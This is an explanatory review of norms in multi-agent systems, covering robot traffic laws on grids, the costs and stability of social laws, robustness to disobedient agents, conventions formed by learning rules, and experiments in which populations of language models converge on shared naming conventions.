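# Norms in multi-agent systems: collective benefits, individual costs and ways of building them in

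## What norms do for a society of agents, and how to count their cost

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs or robots that act in a shared environment. Each member, called an agent, chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, and those actions can help or hinder the others. A norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that sets a standard of behaviour for the members of such a society. Computer scientists took the idea from human societies, where laws and customs let strangers share roads and markets without individual supervision. Research on artificial norms goes back to the early 1990s, and researchers call the field normative multi-agent systems. They held a symposium in 2005 and three seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, between 2007 and 2012.

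Supporters of norms usually argue that norms benefit the whole society at a cost each agent can accept. They make this argument both for robots that serve a single owner and for programs that compete with one another. The collective gain and the individual cost are both undefined until someone specifies what to add up and what to compare the total with.

### Why designers turned to norms

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, use mobile robots to explain why norms are needed. When several robots share a building, their paths cross, one carries off an object that another needs, and bottlenecks form. A single programmer could plan for all of them, but one person rarely controls every robot. The Gofer project at Stanford, for example, aimed to fill a building with about a hundred robots that members of the department would program individually. Robots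 also come and go, and a single plan would mean reprogramming the rest each time. At the other extreme, everyone programs freely and the robots settle conflicts as they meet, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. Conflicts may then be so frequent that requests swamp the controller or the robots have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a middle course, in which some constraints are set in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

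They call such a rule a social law, meaning a set of restrictions on actions that a designer fixes before the agents run. Formally, it is a list of action-condition pairs, and it forbids each action in every state where the paired condition holds. Each programmer gives up some plans (those that involve driving on the left) in return for a guarantee about how everyone else will behave. The law has to leave agents enough actions to reach their goals while preventing them from foiling each other. Often several laws meet these requirements, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, study the choice among them by two criteria, simplicity and minimality. Minimality means roughly that a law should forbid no more than it has to.

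The review *Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes norms from conventions, which are stable patterns of behaviour that carry no obligation. An agent that ignores a convention may suffer the natural result, such as a collision, but only breaking a norm risks a sanction, which is a consequence such as a fine or a loss of reputation that follows a detected violation. A convention can become a norm. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian street where people keep right because walking is easier when everyone does. Over time they may come to think of keeping right as proper, and some will then do it even in the middle of the night when nobody else is there.

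The vocabulary is not settled. Shoham and Tennenholtz call the same keep-right rule both a "convention" and a "social law". In the Dagstuhl seminar volume *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) give up on a single definition of "norm" because they consider one impossible across the disciplines that use the word.

Whether a society needs sanctions depends largely on who built the agents. In a cooperative setting, the agents share goals or a designer, and the designer can assume they will obey. In a non-cooperative setting, they pursue their own goals and may break a norm when doing so benefits them. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, points out that the theory of social laws had assumed obedience from the start, and that some laws may be irrational to follow once each agent has a different designer.

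Game theorists use "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" differently. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions form among players who can make binding agreements, and how the members divide the proceeds. Non-cooperative game theory assumes that players can't make binding agreements, so any arrangement has to rest on their own incentives. Two rival firms with an enforceable contract are therefore playing a cooperative game in the game theorist's sense, even though their trading programs are in a non-cooperative setting in the other sense, because each serves its own firm.

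### Collective gain and acceptable cost

The collective gain from a norm is the sum of the agents' payoffs with the norm, minus the sum without it, minus what the norm itself costs:

G = Σ uᵢ(with the norm) − Σ uᵢ(without the norm) − (D + M + E)

where uᵢ is the payoff of agent i, and D, M and E are the costs of designing, monitoring and enforcing the norm. The designer pays D once, but M and E recur for as long as the norm is in force. The baseline needs some care. "Without the norm" means whatever the agents would actually do in its absence, and that may be chaos, or constant negotiation, or a tolerable habit they have fallen into by themselves. The same norm can look excellent against chaos and pointless against the habit.

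G need not be positive. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort situations by how far the agents' interests agree, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict, and find room for cooperation in all but pure conflict. There, one agent's gain is exactly another's loss, so the total payoff is fixed and any cost of running a norm makes G negative. Dafoe and colleagues believe that such situations are rare, but the benefit of a norm can be small in other situations too. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, report that in some games no feasible social contract brings more than a negligible benefit over collective selfishness. Haynes and colleagues also note that history is full of harmful norms, such as duelling, which army officers treated as an obligation of honour even where the law forbade it.

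A sum also hides who pays. An agent that obeys when it could have broken the norm gives something up, and that is its cost of compliance. To call the cost acceptable can mean at least three things, each with its own point of comparison:

- Bounded loss: every agent can still reach its goals, and loses at most a known amount compared with having the environment to itself.
- No losers: no agent is worse off than it would be in the same society without the norm.
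- Obedience pays: each agent does at least as well by obeying as by violating, once sanctions count, provided the others obey.

Shoham and Tennenholtz look for laws that limit how much each agent loses. The designer marks certain states as focal and seeks a law under which an agent can always plan a lawful route from one focal state to another, whatever the other agents lawfully do. On their robot grid, a trip about as long as the grid is wide takes at most roughly three times as long as it would for a robot alone. Tennenholtz later restated the idea in terms of payoffs, calling a law "useful" at level t if it leaves every agent at least one action that guarantees a payoff of t, so long as the others conform.

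A norm can pass that test and still leave some agents worse off. For example, under new traffic rules, a delivery robot that used to cut across everyone's path still reaches every shelf it needs to, but later than before. Its owner has grounds to complain even if the warehouse as a whole has gained.

Game theorists ask whether agents benefit from obeying a norm. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) ask this about conventions in *On the emergence of social conventions*, and Tennenholtz asks it about laws. He assumes cautious agents that judge an action by its worst outcome. A law is "stable" only if, while the other agent conforms, no forbidden action would guarantee an agent more than the permitted ones do. Some encounters have no stable law. In others, a law that permits several actions is stable, although no rule dictating a single action to each agent would be. A cautious agent judges deviation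 by the worst the other agent could do within the law, so permitting more actions may make deviation look riskier.

### Two small games

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor. Each can keep to its own right or to its own left. If both make the same choice they pass and earn 1 each, and otherwise they block each other and earn nothing. Robots that choose at random pass half the time, so each can expect 0.5 and the pair 1. A rule to keep right raises the total to 2 and costs neither of them anything, because a robot that goes left while the other keeps right gets 0 instead of 1. The rule passes all three tests, M and E are zero, and G is 1 minus whatever it cost to write the rule. (Against robots that already keep left by habit, G would be zero or less.)

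This kind of pattern fits the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention, which Mellema and colleagues adopt. In a convention, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma that last preference is missing. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
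|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), and the same holds for B. Without a norm, both defect and earn 1. A rule to cooperate raises each payoff to 3 and the sum from 2 to 6, so G is 4 minus the running costs. Neither agent loses, and each can count on 3 as long as the other obeys. But an agent that breaks the rule while the other keeps it earns 5, a temptation of 2. In Tennenholtz's terms, the law is useful at level 3 and unstable. A different restriction would not solve this, because an agent whose partner may still defect can be sure of at most 1. Any law that guarantees both agents more than 1 therefore has to forbid both of them to defect.

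The designer therefore has to change the payoffs. Suppose a monitor catches a violation with probability p and the violator then pays a fine s. Obeying pays at least as well as violating when

3 ≥ 5 − p·s, that is, s ≥ 2/p.

If the monitor catches every violation, a fine of 2 is enough. If it catches half of them, the fine must be at least 4, and if it catches one in ten, at least 20. These fines are also enough when the other agent defects, because the temptation is then only 1.

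False accusations increase the fine needed to deter violations and make obedient agents pay it sometimes. If the monitor catches half of all violations but also fines an obedient agent one time in ten, the condition becomes 3 − 0.1s ≥ 5 − 0.5s. The fine must then be at least 5, and an obedient agent loses at least 0.5 on average. A fine paid to another agent leaves the total unchanged, but a penalty of lost time or exclusion from the system reduces the collective gain. As Andrighetto and colleagues remark, agents do the monitoring, so it can miss violations, and other agents may find ways to block a sanction. They also warn that among people a fine can increase violations, because it destroys the moral motive for complying. The arithmetic above omits this effect, which is reasonable only for programs whose choices depend solely on payoffs.

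If monitoring and enforcement cost more than 4 per encounter, the two agents are better off living with defection. Individual payoffs matter as well as the total, because a norm can raise the total while leaving one agent worse off. A rule that obliges A to cooperate and leaves B free gives them 0 and 5. Their total rises from 2 to 5, a collective gain of 3 before costs, but A's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

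### Can agents read the norm, and can they break it?

Designers also build norms in differently, and one difference is whether anything in the system represents the norm. An explicit norm exists as data that the agents or their platform can read, compare and change. An implicit norm exists only in the agents' code, in the permitted steps of a protocol or in a pattern of behaviour. Mellema and colleagues observe that norms are implicit in many social simulations, where the program contains no norm and the researcher sees one in what most agents do. A rule in the designer's specification is also implicit if no agent or platform reads it at run time.

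Norms also differ in whether an agent can choose to violate them. Regimentation hard-wires the rule into the agent or its platform, so the forbidden action is unavailable. Enforcement leaves violation possible, but detects it and attaches a consequence. An agent engages in normative reasoning when it uses an explicit norm to decide what to do, including whether to obey the norm.

The answers combine as follows.

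- Implicit and hard-wired: a robot whose motion program contains no manoeuvre for driving on the left. It keeps right without holding any rule that says so.
- Explicit and hard-wired: a metro gate whose software reads the fare rules from a table and stays shut without a valid ticket. The electronic institutions that some researchers built for auctions work on the same principle, with a platform that refuses illegal moves.
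- Explicit and open to violation: a travel-planning program that stores the rule "passengers must hold a ticket" together with the fine and the chance of an inspection, and works out whether to buy one.
- Implicit and open to violation: a learning program that has stopped taking a shared resource because penalties used to follow, and that may start again when the penalties stop. It weighs consequences, but it has no norm in front of it to reason about, so this is choice without normative reasoning.

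Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, use the term "normative multiagent system" only for systems that have explicit norms, let agents decide whether to follow them, and specify how far agents may modify them. They treat norms as soft constraints. A specification that simply rules out illegal behaviour does not cover what should happen when such behaviour occurs anyway. They add that permissions are hard to express as constraints. Other researchers have since compared how an agent behaves when the same rule is represented as a constraint, a goal or an obligation.

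Writing norms down has advantages that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described for human law and that Haynes and colleagues apply to agents. When norms are unwritten, members are unsure what the rules are, nobody can change them quickly on purpose, and punishment is haphazard. Legal systems address these problems with rules for recognising what counts as law, changing it and judging violations. However, agents need no machinery to read or interpret an implicit norm, and in the corridor such machinery would be a waste.

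Hard-wiring obedience removes the temptation to break a norm, and with it the need for fines, but designers cannot always use it. Haynes and colleagues give two reasons. Designers may lack the means to watch every agent and block every harmful act, and an agent that cannot depart from the rules may be unable to solve a problem the designer did not foresee. Andrighetto and colleagues add that hard-wiring can enforce a prohibition, as when a gate stops a passenger without a ticket (unless the passenger breaks it), but cannot make an autonomous buyer meet an obligation to pay. The seller has to hold back the goods until the money arrives, or refuse to deal with that buyer again.

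## Traffic laws for robots on a shared grid

Norms are easiest to evaluate when every agent obeys and the designer can calculate what the agents lose by obeying. Shoham and Tennenholtz study such a case, with robots that move along the aisles of a warehouse or supermarket. They reject both using a single programmer for all the robots and having the robots negotiate at every encounter. They see these as opposite ends of one scale, since the first in effect imposes a law that dictates every move and the second amounts to an empty law.

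The aisles form a grid of n by n points, and m robots move on it in step with a common clock. At each tick a robot goes to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. A move normally costs one unit of time and one unit of energy, but the first move after a stop costs c units of each, where c is greater than 1. Standing still takes time and uses no energy. Two robots on the same point have collided. Each robot receives targets at random times and has to visit them, and the designer does not know the targets in advance. A traffic law has to prevent every collision and still let every robot reach every point. (Banning all movement would prevent collisions too.)

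### From a snake to one-way streets

The traffic laws that robots can follow depend on what they can sense. Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot detect each other. They all follow one closed route that snakes through the rows and visits every point once, and they move constantly at the same speed, so they never collide. Because the law fixes every move, the programmer has nothing to plan. Each robot can reach any target in on the order of n² steps, but a robot whose target is just behind it has to travel around almost the entire grid.

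Suppose instead that a robot can see others up to one point away, including diagonally. The designer could number the robots and let them move in turns, but a trip would take roughly m times as long, and adding a robot would mean reprogramming the rest. Familiar rules such as giving way to the right soon lead to deadlock, in which robots wait for each other forever. Traffic Law 2 therefore lays a coarse grid of lanes, much like one-way streets in a town, over the original grid. The lanes enclose blocks of 2m by 2m points. A robot travels to a target inside a block as follows.

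1. On the lanes, robots drive right in odd rows and left in even rows, down in odd columns and up in even columns.
2. At a junction, whoever arrived first goes first. If two robots arrive together, the one on the column has priority.
3. A robot may turn from a row into a column, or back, at most k times before it leaves the lanes, where k is a small constant.
4. The robot enters the block at the left end of its lowest row and drives towards the right-hand corner. When it gets there, or finds another robot directly in front, it stops and waits for 2n + ckm time units.
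5. From that corner it travels to the opposite corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps, choosing a path that passes its target, and then leaves the block by a fixed exit route.

Robots may not stop anywhere else unless the robot in front has stopped.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's results depend on the rules inside the block, which they concede look strange. Every permitted path between the two corners has the same length, so a robot that sets off earlier is always closer to the far corner than one that sets off later, and the two can never be on the same point. The long wait gives other robots time to reach their own targets, so no robot has to wait for any other more than k times.

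They prove that the law prevents all collisions and that a trip which takes a lone robot t time units takes at most t + 2n + o(n) under the law, where o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. The proof assumes that the grid is large relative to the number of robots, m, which grows no faster than the square root of n. On long trips the robot uses almost no extra energy, because it can shut down its engine while it waits. The programmer still decides in what order to visit several targets and which way to drive.

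Most of the added time is the wait, and Traffic Law 3 simply drops it. A trip then takes about ct time units, which is attractive when c is small. Shoham and Tennenholtz draw a practical lesson from this: building robots that accelerate quickly and cheaply may matter more than building a sophisticated communication scheme. (Traffic Law 4 reserves different lanes for different speeds.)

Traffic Law 5 is for larger numbers of robots, up to almost n. The whole grid is a single block, and the robots drive from one corner to the opposite one by any shortest path and come back along the border. Each robot can reach any target within 4n time units, without stopping or using sensors. A robot with several targets may need more than one lap to reach them all.

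### The laws on a grid of 100 by 100

The formulas are easier to judge with an example in which n = 100, there are ten robots, the restart cost c is 1.5, and a lone robot would reach the target in 100 steps.

| | Time bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | t | 100 |
| Law 1 (snake) | order n² | up to 9,999 |
| Law 2 (one-way lanes with a wait) | t + 2n + o(n) | 300 plus a remainder |
| Law 3 (one-way lanes, no wait) | about ct | about 150 |
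| Law 5 (whole grid as one block) | 4n | at most 400 |

The "factor of 3" that Shoham and Tennenholtz give for a trip of this length comes from Law 2, since n + 2n = 3n. It holds asymptotically, as the grid becomes very large. Here the wait alone is 2n + ckm = 200 + 15k. They do not give a value for k, but if a robot may turn four times, the wait is 260 and the trip takes at least 360. Queues at junctions add to this, as does the set route through the block, which can be more than 50 steps long, so the loss is a factor of 3.6 or more. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 with 100 robots, the same calculation gives a wait of 20,600 on a trip of 10,000, or a factor of 3.06.

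Short trips do worse at any size, because the wait doesn't shrink with the distance. A robot on a lane needs at least 270 time units to reach a target ten steps away inside a block. At this size Law 2 is also not much faster than Law 5, which guarantees 400 time units for up to 99 robots. Law 2 does use less energy, because a robot spends most of the trip with its engine off, while a robot under Law 5 may drive for 400 steps.

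These bounds all compare a robot under the law with a robot that has the building to itself. They show that each robot's loss is limited, but measuring the collective gain would require a comparison with the same robots without the law. A rough estimate suggests that the gain from Law 2 may be small or even negative, since the sparse traffic that the proof assumes also makes conflicts rare. If ten robots wandered independently over 10,000 points, a robot on a 100-step trip would have about a 9 per cent chance of landing on the same point as another. Robots that could see one step ahead would usually avoid this by stepping aside, and on average would lose far less time than they spend waiting under the law.

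Law 2 guarantees that there will be no collisions or deadlock, which may be worth the time if a crash is very expensive. The case for Law 5 is stronger, because with 99 robots the same estimate gives about one collision per trip. Shoham and Tennenholtz call the grid an idealised domain and ask readers to treat it mainly as a demonstration.

### What a law does to a plan

The second half of their work describes social laws in general, as actions paired with the conditions that forbid them. The new element is how the model predicts the result of an action. Predicting exactly what happens when a car turns left would require the position and action of every other car, which no driver knows. If the model ignores the other cars, it can predict only that the car will either complete the turn or crash. Shoham and Tennenholtz take an intermediate approach and make the prediction depend on the law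 in force, so that under certain traffic rules the model predicts that the car will complete the turn.

In symbols, T(s, a, L) is the set of states in which an agent may end up if it takes action a in state s under law L. The set is empty if L forbids a in s. If L′ is a stricter law than L, then

T(s, a, L′) ⊆ T(s, a, L).

Adding prohibitions can only remove possible outcomes, so a stricter law makes the remaining plans more reliable. It also leaves fewer plans, because a legal plan may use only permitted actions. A law is useful if it guarantees every agent a legal plan from any of the designer's focal states to any other. The plan may branch, with later actions depending on the results of earlier ones.

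A traffic law for a road junction can be too loose or too strict. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider a rule that lets a vehicle enter only if the crossing road is free. The rule prevents the crashes that could happen without it, but two vehicles that arrive together may each wait forever for the other to leave. Having vehicles cross one at a time, in rotation, prevents both problems. Researchers call the search for a law between these extremes the golden mean problem.

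Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a law-design problem. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the solver must make each letter true or false so that every clause is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz construct an agent that must pass through one state for each clause. In the state for the clause above, the action "x" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action "not x", and the other actions work the same way. A law that gets the agent through every state therefore gives a consistent choice of truth values that solves the puzzle, so a fast method for finding laws would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

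A slow search is acceptable because the designer looks for a law only once, before the robots start. Some systems also have enough structure to make the search fast. For example, a robot's state may consist of a few separate components, such as its location and arm position, with only a handful of laws affecting each. People can also often see that a law works without any search, just as they know that keeping right prevents head-on collisions without simulating drivers' routes.

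### Choosing among laws that work

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz use two criteria to choose among useful laws, minimality and simplicity, which can conflict. Their main example is a circular track with stations, where each vehicle can see two stations ahead and two behind. "Always move clockwise" is a useful law for this track, but it is stricter than necessary. A looser law lets a vehicle stand still unless another is directly behind it, and reverse if the two stations behind it are free. This law is minimal, meaning that no other useful law permits everything it permits and more. Giving vehicles more freedom to stop or reverse would cause collisions unless the designer also restricted forward movement.

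The extra freedom helps when goals or surroundings change after the designer has finished, but it requires more of the vehicle. Under the clockwise law, a vehicle does the same thing everywhere and needs no sensors. Under the looser law, it must tell three kinds of situation apart, and a faulty sensor could make it break the law by accident. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this with overtaking on a country road at night, when a ban may be safer than a rule that relies on seeing oncoming cars. They call a law simple if the designer can't merge any of the situations it distinguishes and still have a useful law.

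On the circular track no law is both minimal and simple, because the designer can always simplify a law that distinguishes several situations to "always move clockwise", and can always loosen a law that treats every situation alike. On an n by n square grid, a variant of Law 5 is both minimal and simple. Robots go down the left edge and right along the bottom, then climb from the bottom right corner to the top left by steps up and to the left. Each robot can choose its route up and needs to know only its own position. Every route up takes 2(n − 1) steps, so every lap takes 4(n − 1), and robots that start at different points on the border never catch each other. A 100 by 100 grid has room for 396 robots.

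Improving a law can be as hard as finding one. Deciding whether the designer can lift even one prohibition without making the law useless is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the logic puzzles above.

### If a robot disobeys

The proofs about the grid all assume that every robot obeys the law. The law is implicit and hard-wired, existing only in the robots' programs, so only a programmer or a fault can cause a breach. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents but leave the question open. Under Law 1, if a robot breaks down on the route, the one behind can't see it and will hit it. Under Law 2, a programmer who cares more about time than energy may be tempted to skip the wait, which in the worked case would save 260 of the 360 time units.

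One reply is to choose stable laws, which cautious agents have no reason to break. Tennenholtz uses an investment example to show why such a law may need to leave some choice open. Two agents can each invest in A, B, C or D, and each earns a reasonable return if both choose A or B. If the law tells one agent to invest in A, the other can profit at its expense by choosing D, and if the law prescribes B, the other can do so by choosing C. But D does badly against B, and C against A. A law that bans C and D but lets each agent choose between A and B therefore makes both deviations too risky for a cautious agent.

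No stable law exists if one agent wants to match the other's choice, the other wants to avoid a match, and no two outcomes have the same payoff. Under any law, at least one agent would then have a reason to deviate. Where stable laws exist, finding one is again NP-complete, although it becomes tractable when one agent has far fewer options than the other. Stability protects only against deliberate, self-interested violations, so it doesn't help with a broken sensor or a malicious program.

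Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, therefore accept that some agents will disobey and ask whether the law still achieves its purpose. They doubt that incentives or penalties can fully solve the problem, since violations may be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose across borders. They represent a system as a graph of states joined by transitions, each labelled with the agent that causes it. A law forbids some transitions. To test it against disobedience, they delete the forbidden transitions of the agents that comply, keep those of the agents that don't, and check whether the designer's objective still holds.

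In one example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a PC, and d only a scanner. The law says that an agent which holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn, and the objective is that every agent keeps getting what it needs. If a or b disobeys, it can keep the printer forever and shut the other out. If c and d both disobey, they can keep both scanners, leaving none for b. The law therefore works if a, b and at least one of c and d comply. If the designer knows how many agents will disobey but not which ones, the law isn't guaranteed to work even when only one does.

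Testing whether a given group's compliance is enough to achieve an objective is hard in general, because extra compliance can sometimes defeat an objective that only requires some outcome to remain possible. The test is easy for objectives that must hold however events unfold, such as "no collision ever occurs". The longer paper *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* adds a formal language for such questions, so that software for checking programs could answer them.

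Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, use planning software to look for ways a law can fail. Each agent has a plan that would work if it were alone, and the planner searches for an order of events in which the plans fail together. If it finds none, the law is robust for agents that pursue their own goals. A stricter version of the test assumes that the other agents only want to obstruct. These hostile agents still obey the law, so the test doesn't cover disobedience.

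Karpas and colleagues try their method on a junction where cars arrive from four directions. Without a law, the planner finds a crash. A rule to wait until the next position is clear leads to a deadlock. Adding a rule to yield to the right still leads to a deadlock, because four cars can each be waiting for the next. The law passes when only cars from the north and south yield and no car enters a blocked junction. Each check on the junction takes a fraction of a second. On 66 standard planning problems, the planner finishes 63 within a five-minute limit. However, Karpas and colleagues had no reason to expect robust laws in those problems, so the times mostly measure how fast the method finds a flaw. Proving that a law has no flaws may take longer.

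Disobedience can also be a sign that a law is bad. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that monitors behaviour and identifies the type of disobedience before choosing a response. It punishes some violations and also logs them as evidence that the norm may need reform. It punishes trolls too, but gives them no influence over the reform. For example, if many programmers made their robots skip the wait in Law 2, the designer would have good reason to consider Law 3.

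## Conventions formed by copying, and agents that recognise a rule

A designer can write traffic laws only for choices known in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe a factory where robots have been working for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can join the parts with either of two widgets. Both work, but if two robots choose different widgets, fitting their parts together requires an expensive conversion. The widgets are only three years old, so the programmer could not have written a rule about them. But the programmer could have given the robots a general way of learning from experience, and the group might then settle on one widget by itself, forming a convention that exists only as an implicit norm.

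### Repeating what has paid

In their 1997 paper on conventions, Shoham and Tennenholtz study a learning rule called highest cumulative reward. Each agent keeps a running total of what each action has earned it and switches only when another action has a higher total than its current one. Agents meet in random pairs, and each gains 1 if they make the same choice and loses 1 if they don't. An agent does not have to know the payoffs in advance or see what its partner did.

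Suppose five robots, A to E, meet in a corridor. A, B and C start by keeping right, D and E by keeping left, and all totals start at zero.

| Meeting | Result | Totals afterwards (right, left) | Who changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | blocked | A (−1, 0), D (0, −1) | A to left, D to right |
| B and C | pass on the right | B (1, 0), C (1, 0) | nobody |
| A and B | blocked | A (−1, −1), B (0, 0) | nobody |
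| A and C | blocked | A (−1, −2), C (0, 0) | A to right |
| D and E | blocked | D (−1, −1), E (0, −1) | E to right |

In the first meeting A and D swap sides, because each now has a total of −1 for the side it used and 0 for the side it hasn't tried. A then loses a point twice on the left and goes back to the right. After five meetings all the robots keep right. Each later meeting adds 1 to both robots' totals for keeping right, so no robot changes sides again. The order of the meetings matters. If E had met B instead of D in the last meeting, B would have moved to the left and E to the right, and the group would have stayed divided.

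Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that in this game the reward rule produces the same behaviour as a rule of copying the majority, although none of these robots sets out to imitate the others. With only two options, a loss always means that the partner did the opposite, so a robot that follows its totals also ends up doing what it has seen others do most often.

They also prove that a group which runs for long enough will almost certainly reach a convention, and will then never leave it. With n agents, no rule based only on an agent's own experience can guarantee this in fewer than roughly n log n meetings. Random pairing takes about that long to select every agent at least once, and an agent learns nothing until its first meeting.

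In simulations with 100 agents, the reward rule came close to this limit. After 800 meetings, or 16 per agent on average, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents erased their memory each time they changed action, the number of successful trials rose to 3,298. Agents did best when they remembered only the most recent 2n to 3n meetings, where n is the number of agents in the group. With a memory of 3n meetings, the whole group agreed in fewer than 3n log n meetings, or about 1,400 for 100 agents if the logarithm is natural.

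Forgetting helps because old experience reflects what the others did before they changed. Suppose a robot has passed others on the right 100 times and then moves to a building where everyone keeps left. If it remembers every meeting, it will be blocked 101 times before it changes sides. If it remembers only the last ten, it will change after six.

Shoham and Tennenholtz apply the same rule to a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a defector takes 3 from a cooperator. Everyone eventually cooperates and keeps cooperating, even though any agent could earn 3 instead of 1 by defecting. The agents compare running totals, and in a cooperating group the total for cooperation keeps growing, so they never switch. A single agent that calculated the gain from defecting would exploit them all. The process is also so slow that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider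 it useless for most practical purposes. Copying works much less well when agents can gain by breaking the pattern than when they only need to match each other.

### Sixteen ways of copying

Walker and Wooldridge (1995), in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare rules that agents can use to copy each other's conventions. A hundred agents look for food on a grid of 15 by 15 squares and may attack each other to get it. Each of four possible conventions would reduce the fighting by giving precedence to agents in one position, either on the right, on the left, above or below. Every agent starts with a randomly chosen convention and watches which ones the others use.

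Walker and Wooldridge test four basic rules. An agent may rely on its own observations, clear its memory after each change of convention, exchange memories with nearby agents of its own type, or tell its neighbours about a convention once it has seen that convention succeed often enough. They combine each rule with four thresholds for changing. The agent may need to see an alternative more often than its current convention, more than twice as often, or more than four times as often, or the threshold may rise with each change it makes. The table gives the average share of agents using the most popular convention after about 300 interactions, with the largest number of changes by any one agent in brackets.

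| | Simple majority | Double | Quadruple | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations | 75% (9) | 73% (5) | 74% (3) | 84% (5) |
| Memory cleared after a change | 82% (20) | 77% (11) | 76% (10) | 77% (11) |
| Memories shared within a type | 76% (57) | 75% (24) | 74% (6) | 79% (7) |
| Successes shared | 99% (26) | 80% (4) | 73% (3) | 86% (4) |

Changes matter because in practice they have a cost, as when an organisation moves to a new computer operating system. Combining shared successes with a simple majority rule produced almost complete agreement, but one agent switched convention 26 times. With a double majority rule, no agent switched more than four times, but agreement fell to 80 per cent. Walker and Wooldridge suggest that this second combination may be the best overall.

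They say they don't know why sharing successes works so well. Exchanging whole memories within a type barely helped, although it had been among the best methods in earlier experiments by Shoham and Tennenholtz. Agents that run out of energy die, and their replacements start with no memories and a random convention, which probably lowers all the figures.

### Language models agreeing on a name

The agents in these studies follow a rule that a programmer wrote. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examines whether conventions also form among large language models, which receive no explicit rule for choosing. It uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for the much stronger systems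 of 2026.

In the standard experiment, 24 copies of one model play a naming game. Two agents, paired at random, each choose a letter from the same list of ten, which is shuffled for each agent. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't, with no reward for agreement across the group. The prompt lists both choices and the points from each of the agent's last five encounters. It tells the agent to maximise its own score and does not mention that the other player comes from a larger group.

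At first most pairs failed and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter took over. In three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. With Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

Some letters were more likely to win than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. When the list had ten letters and no "A", Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference before they had any memories, but their groups still favoured certain letters.

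Flint Ashery and colleagues trace how this collective bias develops over three choices in a simpler game with Llama 3.1 and two letters, Q and M.

1. On the first choice, the agent picks M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not a significant preference.
2. On the second, it nearly always repeats a letter that has just matched (99 per cent) and nearly always changes after a failure (97 per cent). The two letters are still about even.
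3. On the third, the symmetry breaks. An agent that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over all histories, M now has 56 per cent.

This small lead grows because agents meet M more often in successful encounters and repeat it. A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss the bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of models for bias as well as individual models.

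They also test how easily a minority can overturn a convention. They start with a group that has agreed on one letter and add agents that always use the other. If there are enough of these committed agents, the whole group switches. The threshold depends on the model and on the letter, since a letter that groups tend to favour is harder to dislodge. It ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, which is a single agent in the groups of 48 used for that model, to 67 per cent, a majority, with Llama 2. Some groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. An experiment with people that they cite found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

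Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg have challenged the findings, and Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer two of their objections in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. One objection is that agreement is trivial if agents repeat the last word that worked. The reply is that different pairs first succeed with different words, so the group could not agree if agents kept repeating their own.

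The more serious objection is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, and that the models may be reproducing the known outcome. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, all of them answered, in every repetition, that there was one other player. Published work on the naming game mostly concerns populations, so these answers suggest that the models were not reproducing a memorised account of it. Memorisation would also not explain why groups give up an established letter when a few agents keep using another.

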